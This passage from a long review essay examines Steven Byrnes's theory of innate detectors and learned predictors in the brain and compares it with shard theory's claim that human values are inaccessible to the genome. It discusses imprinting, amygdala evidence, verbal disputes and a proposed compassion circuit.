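Errors in the innate signal also carry over to any predictor that learns from it. Byrnes expects an innate spider detector to react to centipedes and harmless spiders and to miss a dangerous spider that looks odd and keeps still. A predictor that learns from this detector may come to respond to the word "spider", to webs and to one corner of the basement. Some of these responses are useful, since spiders do live in basements, but the predictor has no independent signal to correct the error about centipedes. It can also add new errors. The toddler's sweat weight of 0.625 means that merely thinking of a locker room exceeds the threshold of 0.5, even when nobody there plans to eat.

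Predictors also need suitable experience, sometimes at a particular age. Byrnes explains imprinting in geese with a predictor for "mother" that learns only between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. A simple innate detector supplies the ground truth, and it accepts even boots and boxes. Learning then stops permanently. This works for most goslings, because the large thing nearby is their mother. But a gosling that has spent those three hours with a boot may follow the boot, and later experience won't correct the predictor. The disgust predictor has a milder version of this problem. If the toddler never meets anything foul, both of her weights stay at zero, and she doesn't react to her brother's announcement.

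Stopping the learning can also keep a single false alarm from erasing a useful response. When the girl hears her brother's announcement, the predictor forecasts 0.72, but no foul taste reaches her tongue. The forecast is wrong, but it is useful if it keeps her from joining in. If the missing taste counted as a ground truth of 0, the formula would cut both weights, and the same announcement the next day would produce a forecast of only 0.27. That is below the threshold, so she would no longer react.

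Defer-to-predictor mode prevents some of this. As long as she keeps thinking about the armpit and the innate circuit gets no direct evidence, the circuit returns the forecast as the ground truth, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. But she won't think about the armpit for long. In Byrnes's model, when the thought changes, the new forecast normally serves as ground truth for the one just before it. If she thought about dinner next, the low forecast for dinner would weaken the forecast for the armpit.

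Byrnes therefore needs something that turns learning down or off at the right moments. His example is a person doing maths homework who hears a phone alarm and remembers an appointment. The thought of the appointment may be pleasant or unpleasant, but that is no evidence about whether taking the square root of both sides was a good idea. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he adds a role for attention. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. Without some safeguard, the predictor would connect Taylor Swift with the alarm caused by the spider. Byrnes proposes that the innate detector first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. His proposed circuit for compassion needs a similar arrangement, since a predictor of one's own pain would otherwise learn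 to stop responding to the pain of others.

This makes the innate part of the mechanism more complicated than the one-line rule for disgust. The genome has to specify not only what the innate circuit does with the prediction, but also when each predictor learns and what the person must be attending to at the time. It is hard to judge how much complexity this adds, because one attention mechanism might serve many predictors.

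### Evidence for the wiring

There is fairly good evidence that brains contain circuits that learn from ground truth. Neuroscientists widely agree that the cerebellum learns this way, an idea that goes back to work by David Marr and James Albus around 1970. Byrnes, however, finds most accounts of where the cerebellum's ground truth comes from unconvincing. Fruit flies have small learning circuits with recognisable versions of all the parts, including cells that carry context, dopamine cells that supervise the learning, and output cells. *Two subsystems* suggests that these circuits and the human cortex may descend from a common ancestor.

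Byrnes also finds some support for the innate side in a 1982 study, in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after their cortex was surgically removed. He calls the study suggestive but not definitive, because the surgery removes only part of what he counts as the Learning Subsystem.

The loop between the two is less certain. Byrnes thinks that most of the predictors behind bodily reactions are small clusters of cells in the amygdala and two neighbouring regions, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens. Their forecasts would go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and dopamine cells in the midbrain would send back either the ground truth or the error (he isn't sure which). He cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two groups of amygdala cells with different origins in the embryo. The groups became active in very different circumstances and connected to very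 different cells downstream. We would expect this if the genome specifies separate pathways for separate jobs, but it doesn't show that either group learns to forecast an innate signal.

A 2020 study by Verharen and colleagues offers closer evidence of the returning line. It described dopamine cells that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. By Byrnes's count, four of the five regions these cells seem to supervise contain predictors of the bodily kind. If a mouse freezes in terror, a predictor for freezing ought to receive a signal like that. But the match depends on Byrnes's own view of which regions hold such predictors. He also cites a 2008 description of the outputs from these regions as an extremely disorderly tangle of fibres. He thinks hundreds of separate lines would look like that, though plenty of other arrangements presumably would too. He has dropped another study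 from his case because the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had a different explanation.

None of these studies traces the whole loop for disgust, or for any human social reaction. Byrnes hasn't simulated his basic circuit either; he says he ran through it in his head. One commenter worried that if a predictor's forecast returns as its own ground truth 0.3 seconds later, the predictor could get stuck in an oscillation, because any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds would be a perfect forecast. Byrnes answered that if a predictor's inputs stay the same, its output can't change unless its weights do, and that the weights could change slowly. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and a simulation might settle the point.

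Byrnes argues partly by elimination. If the cortex learns from scratch, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. He acknowledges that a critic could instead conclude from the difficulty of building them that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

Byrnes's confidence varies with the part of the theory. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he calls the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the control of learning through attention, and describes his particular circuits for social instincts as speculative and at best oversimplified. He has written elsewhere that he has a favourable impression of the amygdala anatomy but no very solid evidence either way. In the 2026 abstract of the same work, he says that neuroscience research supports many of the ideas he combines, including supervised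 learning in the amygdala, and he presents the combination as a sketch. An essay in Asterisk praises his synthesis of the literature, but its author had argued since 2016 that evolution built many highly specific training signals into the brain, and so was already sympathetic to this kind of theory.

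## The argument that the genome cannot reach learned concepts

Byrnes's learned predictors are one answer to the problem of how the genome could reach learned concepts, which Turner doubts evolution ever solved. Turner described the problem in his 2022 post, which he introduced as related to Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Turner inferred that the innate circuits behind human values must be relatively simple, while Byrnes went on to look for an indirect connection between innate circuits and learned concepts.

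### The argument and the alternatives to it

Turner introduces the problem with an AI system whose designers want it to value trees. They might write code that counts the trees in the system's world model and rewards a high count, but they have to write the code before training, when there is no world model yet. They can't tell which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or in what form. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle with a human brain, and he calls it information inaccessibility. His argument goes roughly like this:

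1. People learn concepts such as death, family and status within their lifetimes.
2. The neurons that store a given concept differ from person to person, so the genome cannot specify their location in advance.
3. An innate circuit can detect a thought only if the genome connects it to the neurons that store the relevant concept.
4. The genome therefore cannot hardcode a circuit that detects thoughts of death, family or status.
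5. The innate circuitry behind human values is therefore relatively simple.

Turner's list of undetectable thoughts also includes seeking power, cheating on a partner and being scammed. He doesn't deny that most people come to love their families or resent being cheated. He had previously assumed that an innate circuit detected and rewarded the thought of helping a friend, so the argument left him needing another explanation.

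Turner says that at least one of three things must be true. Either the genome has overcome the problem and AI developers can too, or the genome has overcome it in a way that developers can't copy, or the genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events. He argues for the third. The first two options are the same as far as human minds are concerned. One commenter thought the genome might reach some concepts and not others, in which case the first and third options would both be partly true.

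Turner's estimate of the chance that this argument is wrong has moved a good deal. He originally gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had built a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking to Ngo, he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's argument about pecking chicks, and in October 2024 he raised it to 30%. The claim he was estimating seems to have shifted slightly along the way, but a premise with a 30% chance of being wrong gives a theory of human values much weaker support than one with a 3% chance.

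### Where the brain stores a concept

*The heritability of human values* objects that the same argument would imply that the genome can't build a spine or a retina. The genome builds these without scanning a finished one, because evolution kept the variants that worked, and a fear of death could have evolved the same way. Pope replied that he was describing a constraint on mechanisms. Chemistry similarly limits how cells can work without preventing them from working. The spine is also an imperfect comparison, because it develops in the same place in everyone, whatever they go on to learn, and a concept of death probably doesn't.

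One commenter, probably Vanessa Kosoy, questioned whether people learn all of these concepts. They proposed that the genome supplies a coarse world model that already includes a concept of other humans. Reward depends on this model, and learning only refines the model, so an innate circuit could find that concept in a known place. The commenter's reasons were mostly mathematical, since this was the best theory they could find of how an agent could have goals that aren't about its own sensations. They cited no evidence that human brains contain such a model.

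Byrnes accepts the premise about location, at least at the level of single cells. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, he imagines a genome that wires temporal lobe neurons 89642 and 976387 to the brain's fear circuits because those neurons will encode death. He finds this implausible. Most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, but that doesn't determine which neurons encode it. Some cultures might have two concepts of death, and small children have none.

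The genome might still use relative position to locate a learned concept. The first visual area reliably learns to detect edges, so perhaps shape detectors always form in a particular place next to it, and the concept of a person in a particular place beyond those. An innate circuit could then check that last place. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. Their concept of a person is probably somewhere else, so the circuit would check the wrong place and they would lack whatever concern for others it normally produces. Yet blind people do care about others. Turner concludes that either the circuit isn't an important cause of their concern or, more likely, it doesn't exist.

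The blindness argument is good against a circuit that everybody needs, but weaker against one that is only one of several routes to the same result. Sighted children might come to care about people partly through such a circuit and partly through voices and touch, while a blind child might need only voices and touch. A commenter doubted the argument for a different reason. Neuroscientists know so little about how the brain's physical layout relates to its computations that a rearranged cortex may not show that the concept of a person has moved in any way that matters. Turner called the argument decisive against relative positions, though he accepts that checking a location is only one way to build a detector.

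His 2024 revision, which followed the discovery of gradient routing, also concerns location. Developers using this method to train a neural network choose which parts of it each piece of training data can change, and what the network learns from that data tends to end up in the chosen parts. If the brain did something similar, an innate face detector might, whenever it fired, direct learning about people to one patch of cortex, and the genome could run a connection to that patch. Turner says it isn't clear that the genome can or does do this. The localization would also be coarse. It might separate thoughts about people from thoughts about food, but probably not thoughts about a cousin from thoughts about a colleague.

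### Proxy matching

Other critics accept that the genome can't specify a concept's location, but deny that it needs to. One of them, Jacob Cannell, argued that evolution must have solved the problem repeatedly, because learned circuits are useful to an animal only if they work together with its older innate ones. In his proposed solution, proxy matching, the genome builds a simple innate detector, the proxy, whose activity correlates with that of some learned circuit. During a critical phase of development, this correlation links the two, and the learned circuit gradually takes over from the proxy. The proxy can be less discriminating than the learned circuit, because it only has to correlate with the right circuit better than with any other at that early stage.

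He thinks that people recognize kin through a process similar to imprinting. A simple proxy for kinship would be how much of the cortex a person devotes to modelling someone, since people usually know their relatives best.

Jealousy takes two steps. First, innate cues such as faces and body shape help determine whom a person is attracted to, and the attraction keeps their attention on that individual. Then a second set of innate detectors responds to signs of interest, such as gaze, smiling, laughter and touching. When the individual directs those signs at somebody else, the combination roughly corresponds to "the person I desire is attracted to another".

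Turner answered a similar proposal by pointing out that all the examples of imprinting rely on direct sensory cues. A large moving shape was never inaccessible to the genome, so imprinting doesn't show that the genome overcame inaccessibility. He also asked what the proxy for being cheated could be, since he found every candidate he had thought of, such as the physical signs of anger, implausible. Pope agreed that the genome can influence what animals learn through their senses, but stressed how imprecise the imprinting circuit is.

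Turner is right about how imprinting starts, but his objection doesn't settle what a learned circuit might eventually respond to. A duckling probably goes on recognizing its mother by sight and sound, but a person can feel jealous over a letter without seeing anyone smile or touch. If innate cues did help train that response, it can now occur without them. Cannell offers little evidence that they did. He notes that people get angry at objects more readily than they get jealous over them. He says his account would predict this, but many other accounts might too.

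In an exchange with Cannell, someone who appears to be Byrnes described how proxy matching might work in the brain. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives visual signals, would calculate whether something fits the proxy, and the result would serve as ground truth for a predictor in the amygdala. In this version, proxy matching and learned predictors are largely the same idea. The superior colliculus may also be distantly related to a very old circuit that makes small fishlike animals swim away when a shadow passes over them.

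### Picking out a concept by examples

Another commenter suggested that the genome could specify a concept through examples. In a deliberately silly version, the genome encodes ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, some process runs through the pictures and finds the neuron that responds most strongly to them, so the genome doesn't have to specify the neuron's location in advance.

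The examples have to rule out rival concepts, even if they don't define the intended one exactly. If all ten pictures show trees in leaf, a neuron for green things might respond as strongly as the neuron for trees. Replacing a few pictures with bare winter trees would lower the green neuron's average response, but it wouldn't rule out a neuron for tall things.

The commenter's general idea was that the genome could encode conditions for a concept to meet, rather than literal pictures. Death, for example, follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A learned concept that met most of these conditions would probably be the right one.

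Pope thought human concepts were too varied for this to work, since cultures have very different notions of death. He also thought that if aversion to death were hardcoded, children should acquire it as soon as they grasp the concept, but adults often have to explain to them that death is bad and that the dead person hasn't just gone away. He added that people can dislike death simply because it would ruin everything else they value. As an example of an aversion evolution didn't prepare him for, he said he would hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal.

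The commenter replied that people need to share only the core of the concept. For example, someone who believes in ghosts still expects a dead lion to be harmless. Turner raised a harder problem, which is that unconsciousness and powerlessness are also learned concepts, so describing death in those terms leaves the same difficulty. He compared the proposal to an alignment idea that nobody can immediately refute but that usually fails when somebody tries it.

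Neither side pointed to a process in the brain that could run such a search. A learned predictor wouldn't need one, because it learns from experience. But people can't learn to fear death from having died, so the training would have to come from something else that innate circuits can detect, such as pain or breathlessness.

### Signals about the state of the body

Jan Kulveit, also commenting on Turner's post, objected that Turner's argument started too late in evolution. Organisms without a nervous system seek food and avoid danger, so the genome already encoded fairly complex goals before animals had a cortex. When the newer learning machinery evolved, it could connect to the old regulatory systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, rather than having to attach goals to raw sensations or learned concepts.

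For example, when a person recognizes a lion, older circuits release stress chemicals, and the brain senses the change in the body and includes it in its picture of the situation. Hunger is similar. Old circuits determine what counts as hungry, the genome in effect sets "not hungry" as a fixed expectation, and the learning machinery finds what in the world fulfills it. Kulveit thought it unclear whether to call this direct or indirect specification.

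Another reader accepted the history but didn't see how it would help the genome produce love for one's family. Hunger corresponds to a measurable state of the body, but having a brother has no obvious equivalent. The reader also thought family might not be very inaccessible to the genome, since relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.

A later review of Turner's post repeated Kulveit's point and said that anyone could check it by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, since the thought alone sets off some of the body's fear response. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed the older circuitry, but asked how anyone knew that the genome has meaningful access to abstract concepts. The example shows that a thought can activate an old circuit with no threat present, but it doesn't settle Turner's question, because the connection could be entirely learned.

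### What learned predictors do to the argument

If learned predictors exist, the premise that an innate circuit must connect to a concept's own neurons is false. The disgust circuit can respond to the thought of licking an armpit because the genome specifies the location of the predictor rather than the location of the thought.

Turner's strict conclusion that the genome can't hardcode a detector that responds when and only when someone thinks about death still holds, even though one of its premises is wrong. A predictor of fear might respond strongly to the thought of death in most adults, but it would also respond to the thought of a dentist's drill, and it wouldn't respond to death in a child who had never heard of it. The looser conclusion, that innate circuits can't respond to what people are thinking about, is wrong.

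Turner and Pope may never have meant the looser conclusion. In the discussion of Turner's post, Pope wrote that the genome has to use "roundabout methods" to influence what people value, such as hardcoded rewards for the experiences that go along with sex. Another commenter suggested an even less direct method for fear of spiders. The visual system might give extra attention to spider-like shapes, which would make people more likely to learn to fear them.

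Neither example includes a connection that carries a learned forecast back to an innate circuit. The commenter who thought the trilemma's options might overlap distinguished two roles for an innate proxy. It could help the brain identify a learned concept, which other circuits could then use as an input, or it could just trigger reward, and the brain would form the concept because it was useful for getting more reward. He thought Turner and Pope were exploring the second possibility, and he expected both to happen. Byrnes's predictors are closer to the first.

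But Turner seems to allow the first as well. In a discussion with the critic from behaviour genetics, he imagined frogs that learn that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, although it leaves no signs that an innate sensory detector could pick up. Evolution might be unable to make frogs avoid the undercurrent itself, but it might still make them avoid the conditions that produce it, if the genome could define those conditions through the senses or "cortisol predictions". Cortisol is a stress hormone, and a circuit that learns from experience to forecast it is what Byrnes means by a learned predictor. This was one remark in a made-up example, so it may not be a settled view, but it suggests that Turner would classify a predictor as a roundabout method.

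Byrnes, though on the other side of the dispute, nearly agrees with him. He doesn't think humans have a hardwired fear of death, and says that if they did, it would have to work in "a more indirect way", presumably through learning algorithms. Shard theorists accept that some tricks can approximately pick out abstractions close to what the senses detect, but expect these tricks to fail for deeper abstractions. Byrnes's predictors have a similar limit, since they need an innate ground truth.

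### Why crude reward doesn't follow

The step from "the genome cannot hardcode concept detectors" to "innate circuitry is relatively simple" needs another premise, that innate reward circuits get their information only from the senses and the body's current state. Without that premise, the circuits could also use any number of learned forecasts, all arriving at places the genome can specify.

Suppose an innate circuit receives ten forecasts, each either high or low, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. The genome could in principle specify a different response to each combination without locating any concept in the cortex. Evolution surely didn't build all 1,024 responses, because the genome has limited room and selection is slow, but those limits are unrelated to whether the genome can reach learned concepts.

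A less extreme case comes from *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, where Byrnes suggests that noticing a rival's suffering can trigger the warm feeling of schadenfreude. A friend's suffering presumably has a different effect. An innate rule that produced both reactions would need a signal that distinguishes friends from rivals and a forecast of the other person's feelings. It would be more complicated than a rule for sugar, but Turner's argument gives no reason to think evolution couldn't have produced it.

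Even with the extra premise, the argument implies that innate reward fires under crude conditions, but not that the rule for when it fires is simple. For example, the innate cute-face detector that Turner accepts might need a long list of conditions about eyes, cheeks and proportions.

Turner's wording is compatible with this, because he claims only relative simplicity. One of his comparisons is with machine learning, where the code for an experiment is simple relative to the network it trains. Byrnes draws a similar contrast between reward circuitry and adult desires, and could accept Turner's comparison without changing his position. But he calls the circuitry "rather complex and intricate in its own way", and says he wouldn't have used the word "crude".

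## What remains of the disagreement without the disputed words

If Byrnes objects only to the word "crude", he and the shard theorists may agree about how the brain works and differ only over how to describe it. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute and have a fairly practical test for it.

### Banning the word

William James gave the best-known example of a dispute about words. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once we know where both of them were at every moment, the only thing left to learn is how people use the phrase.

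The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. In his test, they stop using the word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. They don't have to define the word, which people often can't do. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing on it would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. For example, two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he used the knife, but if they were arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet".

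Chalmers allows for disputes that are only partly verbal, in which people mean different things by a word and also disagree about the facts. The same question can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another. If the sentence used to restate the dispute contains another doubtful word, the parties have to ban that word too.

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual view that people should declare a dispute over if it is merely verbal. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. Byrnes and the shard theorists argued mostly in blog posts and comment threads, where people are less careful. One shard theorist later wrote that he had failed to convey many of his intuitions. A misunderstanding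 is therefore more likely than it would be in a philosophy journal, though this doesn't show that one occurred.

### Signs of agreement

The clearest sign of agreement is in the discussion of the critique from behaviour genetics. A commenter there called shard theory mostly "a sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain, with some suggestive language about shards and some claims about AI added. One of shard theory's two authors, apparently Pope, since the critic then addressed him as Quintin, agreed that the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes, partly through private conversations. He wrote, "I don't know of neuroscience I'm in disagreement with Steve about". He listed some differences, none of which concerned innate reward. They were mainly differences in emphasis, on topics such as how shards bargain with each other, where biases come from and how people reflect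 on morality, and he also wanted to apply the theory to AI systems.

This agreement isn't independent support for either account, because one side took its neuroscience largely from the other. The author also said Byrnes knew a lot more neuroscience than he did, so there could be a disagreement he hadn't noticed. Byrnes thought that the claims under attack were largely based on his own post about learning from scratch, and that something had got lost in "a game of telephone".

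Still, Byrnes and Pope defended much the same position when they each answered the critic. The critic had argued that if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth, heritability should fall with age. For behavioural traits, it tends to rise. (Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes.) Pope answered that the reward system keeps influencing people throughout their lives. Byrnes imagined a girl called Alice whose innate rewards dispose her to like authoritarian ideas. She never hears any during her sheltered childhood, but they appeal to her when she hears them as an adult. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward could have this effect.

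Neither Pope nor Byrnes expects everyone to have the same reward circuits. Pope cited the domestication of foxes, which he thought could not have worked unless the animals' innate reward circuitry varied. He guessed that genes explain about half of the differences between people in a given trait, and Byrnes said he finds twin studies compelling.

Byrnes also more or less endorsed one reader's summary of shard theory, that "only the rewards, learning algorithms, and a few stimulus reactions can be hardcoded". The same reader thought obedience separated the two accounts, because shard theory has no built-in shard for listening to authority. But Byrnes didn't claim that people have such a shard. He suspected that some simple innate reactions contribute to status hierarchies, but pointed out that a child could learn "Don't mess with Elodie or she'll beat me up" without special help from the genome.

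The summary limits the kinds of things the genome can supply, but not how many rewards there are or how elaborate they are. Someone who believes in six innate rewards and someone who believes in six hundred could both accept it, so Byrnes's agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Richard Ngo found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Pope and Turner, partly because of their tone. He thought words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" made their claims sound stronger than such a complex topic allowed. Turner replied that the title of his post, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, accurately described his view, and referred Ngo to his strict standard for what counts as detecting a thought of death. Ngo wasn't speaking for Byrnes, but if a well-informed reader couldn't tell whether he disagreed, the wording was probably obscuring something.

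### "Values" and "desires"

Byrnes has complained repeatedly that Pope and Turner write "values" where he would write "desires". They define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, and they admit the definition is broad, since most people wouldn't list doughnuts among their values.

To show what follows from this definition, Byrnes says he likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and 5,000 other things. He doesn't have a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty to his liking for the river. Experience matters too, and he would like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

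If "values" means likings of this kind, hardly anyone would dispute Pope and Turner's claim that human values are not an incredibly complicated set of genetic drives. The claim could also be true even if people have an elaborate set of innate drives, because it would describe the 5,000 likings and not the drives that helped produce them.

A reader of Pope and Turner's post made a similar complaint. The reader wrote that philosophers would call these things desires, and would mostly use "value" for how good something is. People can believe that something is good without being motivated to bring it about. One of the authors replied that someone who never acts to promote a thing doesn't value it in any way that matters for AI alignment. The reader suggested avoiding the word "value" altogether, which is essentially Chalmers's test, but noted that "desire" may imply consciousness. In Pope's interview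 on the podcast AXRP (2023), the interviewer settled for "desires or values or something".

For cases like this, Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own numbered term. Here, a value-1 is anything that influences a person's decisions in some situation, and a value-2 is what a person judges to be good. Pope, Turner and Byrnes all think that people learn nearly all of their value-1s. Pope and Turner say little about value-2s in their post, and leave moral philosophy and the values that people pick up by imitating others for later. So although the word "values" has caused confusion, it doesn't seem to hide a disagreement between them. If they do disagree, it must be about the rewards from which people learn.

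### Signs of disagreement

The clearest sign of disagreement is that shard theorists reject the view that the genome largely determines people's values in a complicated way. One of the theory's authors contrasted that view with his own, that values are "learned artifacts of simple learning-process-signals".

Byrnes agrees that people learn their desires, but he doesn't think the innate reward signals are simple. He estimates that they would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, which is hard to reconcile with shard theory's description of them as "simple", unless the word again means simple compared with everything an adult wants.

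The author added that he disagreed with the psychological nativism he had read so far, the view that much of the mind's content is innate. He hadn't read much evolutionary psychology, but he expected to find most of it implausible because the genome can't access the learned world model. This is a real disagreement with nativists, but it isn't clear that Byrnes is one of them, since he also rejects innate modules in the cortex. Because the author was predicting his reaction to books he hadn't read, the remark mainly shows how much weight he gave to the inaccessibility argument.

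Turner's replies to the critic were milder. He accepted that evolution had shaped people "a lot" to do particular things in particular situations, and wrote that it had selected genotypes that develop into minds that care more about their own group. But he denied that evolution could directly select an abstract property, such as a certain level of risk aversion, and only that property. The critic then concluded that they broadly agreed. Another commenter thought that most of the apparent disagreement in the discussion came from confusion over terms.

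### Four questions that remain

For this test, we can't use the words "crude", "specific", "hardcoded" or "values". "Innate" may just mean "hardcoded", so for the rest of this section we call a circuit innate only if its rule for issuing reward or penalty would be the same whatever the person had learned. We can still talk about cells, signals, natural selection and what people want.

At least four questions remain. Do innate reward circuits receive learned signals? Did evolution select some of these circuits for particular social functions? Do the circuits evaluate a thought as it occurs, or do they only affect later thoughts by reinforcing earlier ones? If one circuit were different but experience stayed the same, would the person stop caring about one thing and still care about the rest?

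Pope and Byrnes give the same answer about learned signals, and their answers about social functions overlap a good deal. They are more likely to disagree about the other two questions. The dispute therefore seems to be partly about words.

#### Learned signals

Byrnes says yes, since his mechanism depends on learned forecasts returning to innate circuits. Pope gave the same answer in his reply to the critic. He cited Byrnes's predictors as one way the genome keeps influencing people after birth, and wrote that they give the genome "pointers" to parts of the learned world model.

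Pope and Turner's own post, published the month before, is less definite. They ask how the brain works out the penalty when someone sends a drunken text message and later feels embarrassed. The genome can't contain a circuit for text messages, and they say that they "don't really understand how that works yet", so they explain the reward from sugar instead. They also leave aside learned reinforcers, which become rewarding through past association with reward. Byrnes's predictors would easily fit into an account of either the embarrassment or the learned reinforcers.

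When a reader asked how shard theory explains romantic jealousy, one of the authors began his answer with "I don't know." He guessed that people might pick it up from their culture, or might learn it from how unpleasant it is to end up alone. He added that simple reward circuitry wouldn't directly make being alone unpleasant either. People would generalize that feeling from other things they had learned to find rewarding or unpleasant.

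Turner has said less about this than Pope. Apart from his remark about frogs and cortisol predictions, he has mostly argued that the genome can't detect thoughts, though he has been less sure of this since 2024. So the question may be settled between Pope and Byrnes but still partly open between Turner and Byrnes. Pope gave no figure for the number of such signals, and even he might disagree with Byrnes about it.

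#### Social functions

Byrnes uses the term "social instincts" for the circuits he is looking for, which implies that evolution selected at least some of them for their effects on social life. He doesn't need to claim that each one evolved for its present use.

Pope and Turner don't deny that such circuits exist. They suggest that people may have an innate circuit that finds smiles rewarding and an innate tendency to pay attention to things with large eyes. In their example, an adult helps a lost child find its parents at a fair, and the child smiles. The reward strengthens the decision to help, and after enough similar episodes the adult cares about children's happiness and safety. The circuit responds to a social signal, but Pope and Turner don't say whether it evolved to make adults look after children or for some other reason.

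One proponent of shard theory also accepted a paraphrase of the view that included evolutionary nudges towards friendship. His comparison of values to exaptations was about what adults end up wanting, so it leaves open whether evolution selected the underlying circuit for a social purpose. The two sides still differ on how many such circuits there are and what each one does.

The size of that difference is hard to judge because neither side has a full list of innate rewards. In the discussion under Pope and Turner's post, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes wrote that nobody knows what the innate human reward function is or how it works. The commenter was also withholding judgment about proposals for training AI in a similar way "until somebody says exactly what the rewards" are.

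#### Judging a thought as it occurs

In Pope and Turner's account, reward acts mainly after a plan has been carried out. When a child considers a plan for getting juice, the juice shard supports the plan, and the sugar circuit doesn't need to do anything until there is sugar on the tongue. When a reader took shards to be predictions of reward, one of the two researchers replied that they usually aren't, because past rewards shaped them into existence. The reader then gave the example of a person who might still reach for cake after surgery changed how it tastes, despite knowing that they no longer like it.

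In Byrnes's account, the innate circuit also influences the present decision, as when the girl drops the idea of licking her armpit. Her experience trained the forecast of disgust, but the circuit determines how much the forecast counts at that moment.

Both accounts can explain why hunger changes what people choose. Pope and Turner treat hunger as part of the context that activates shards, so a hungry person craves a chocolate bar more than a full person does. The accounts are more likely to differ when a bodily need is new. A context can activate a shard only if earlier rewards have built it, but an innate rule could make a familiar taste attractive the first time the body needs it. A reader raised such a case, about rats short of salt, and one of the authors conceded that shard theory in its purest form "loses points" on it.

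The authors may still be closer than this suggests. Pope and Turner's embarrassed texter receives a penalty for a thought, so they allow thoughts to trigger the reward system in the present. They don't say whether the penalty can make the texter abandon that same thought or only makes similar thoughts less likely in future. Pope's endorsement of predictors doesn't settle this, because he said only that they let the genome steer behaviour after birth.

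#### Changing one circuit

The commenter who appears to be Byrnes partly answered this question under Pope and Turner's post. Someone had suggested that people learn to cooperate because society gives them feedback. He replied that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else, and he thought the innate reward function played "a big role" in the difference. So he expects people with different innate rewards to differ in how much they care about others, even in similar surroundings. But he allowed that other factors might also matter, and sociopaths may differ from other people in more than one circuit.

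Another reader asked Pope and Turner almost the same question about their own example, whether an adult without the smile circuit and the attraction to large eyes would still care enough about children. They don't answer it in their post. They must expect some effect, since in their account a baby who got no reward from sugar wouldn't develop the same desire for juice. But the effect might not be limited to caring about children. If smiles also helped to build the adult's friendships and love of telling jokes, losing the circuit might weaken those a little too, and other rewards, such as touch, might make up for some of the loss. Byrnes doesn't have to predict an effect on only one desire either, because in his account a single innate drive may contribute to several.

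Keeping experience the same is also hard, because a baby who gets no reward from sugar stops reaching for juice and soon has different experiences from other babies. We can avoid this by imagining that the change happens to an adult overnight. She wakes up with the same memories, shards and learned predictors, but one of her innate circuits no longer responds to the forecast it receives when she thinks of a friend in distress.

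If reward works only through past reinforcement, she should care about her friend as much as she did yesterday, and any change should come gradually as new experiences reshape her shards. If the circuit responds to thoughts as they occur, some of her reaction should be missing the first time she thinks of her friend. She might still not lose all her concern at once, because Byrnes's model also includes learned estimates of future reward, which could take time to adjust.

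## Whether shard theory can take in innate compassion and the wish for approval

So far, the circuit that failed in this woman has been described only in outline. Byrnes proposes a more detailed version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he last revised in May 2026. He calls it the compassion/spite circuit and thinks it makes people care about their friends' feelings, enjoy their enemies' misfortunes and want others to like them. The circuit is a good test for shard theory because it is innate and social, and depends heavily on learned predictions.

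### Noticing another person

The circuit first needs a signal that the current thought is about another person. Byrnes assumes that animals have innate detectors for conspecifics (members of their own species). In people, these would respond to cues such as faces, voices and a human gait. He is confident that these detectors exist because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. He thinks the detectors all activate a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

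Nobody has found this flag. Byrnes's best guess is that it is one of the many small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, several of which are involved in social behaviour. He suggests finding the face detector first, then studying the cell groups that receive its output one by one.

The detectors work only when there is somebody to see, hear, smell or touch. But a learned predictor can pick up what usually goes with the flag and then turn it on at the mere thought of a friend. This makes the flag very similar to a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people, which Turner once gave less than a 4% chance of existing. It wouldn't meet his strict standard for a detector, though. In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes points out that people can feel strong concern for a teddy bear. They can also look at someone's deformities instead of the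 face and fail to react to that individual as a person at all.

### Reading the other person's feelings

The circuit also needs a signal for how the other person feels. Byrnes thinks this signal comes from the concepts people form of their own feelings.

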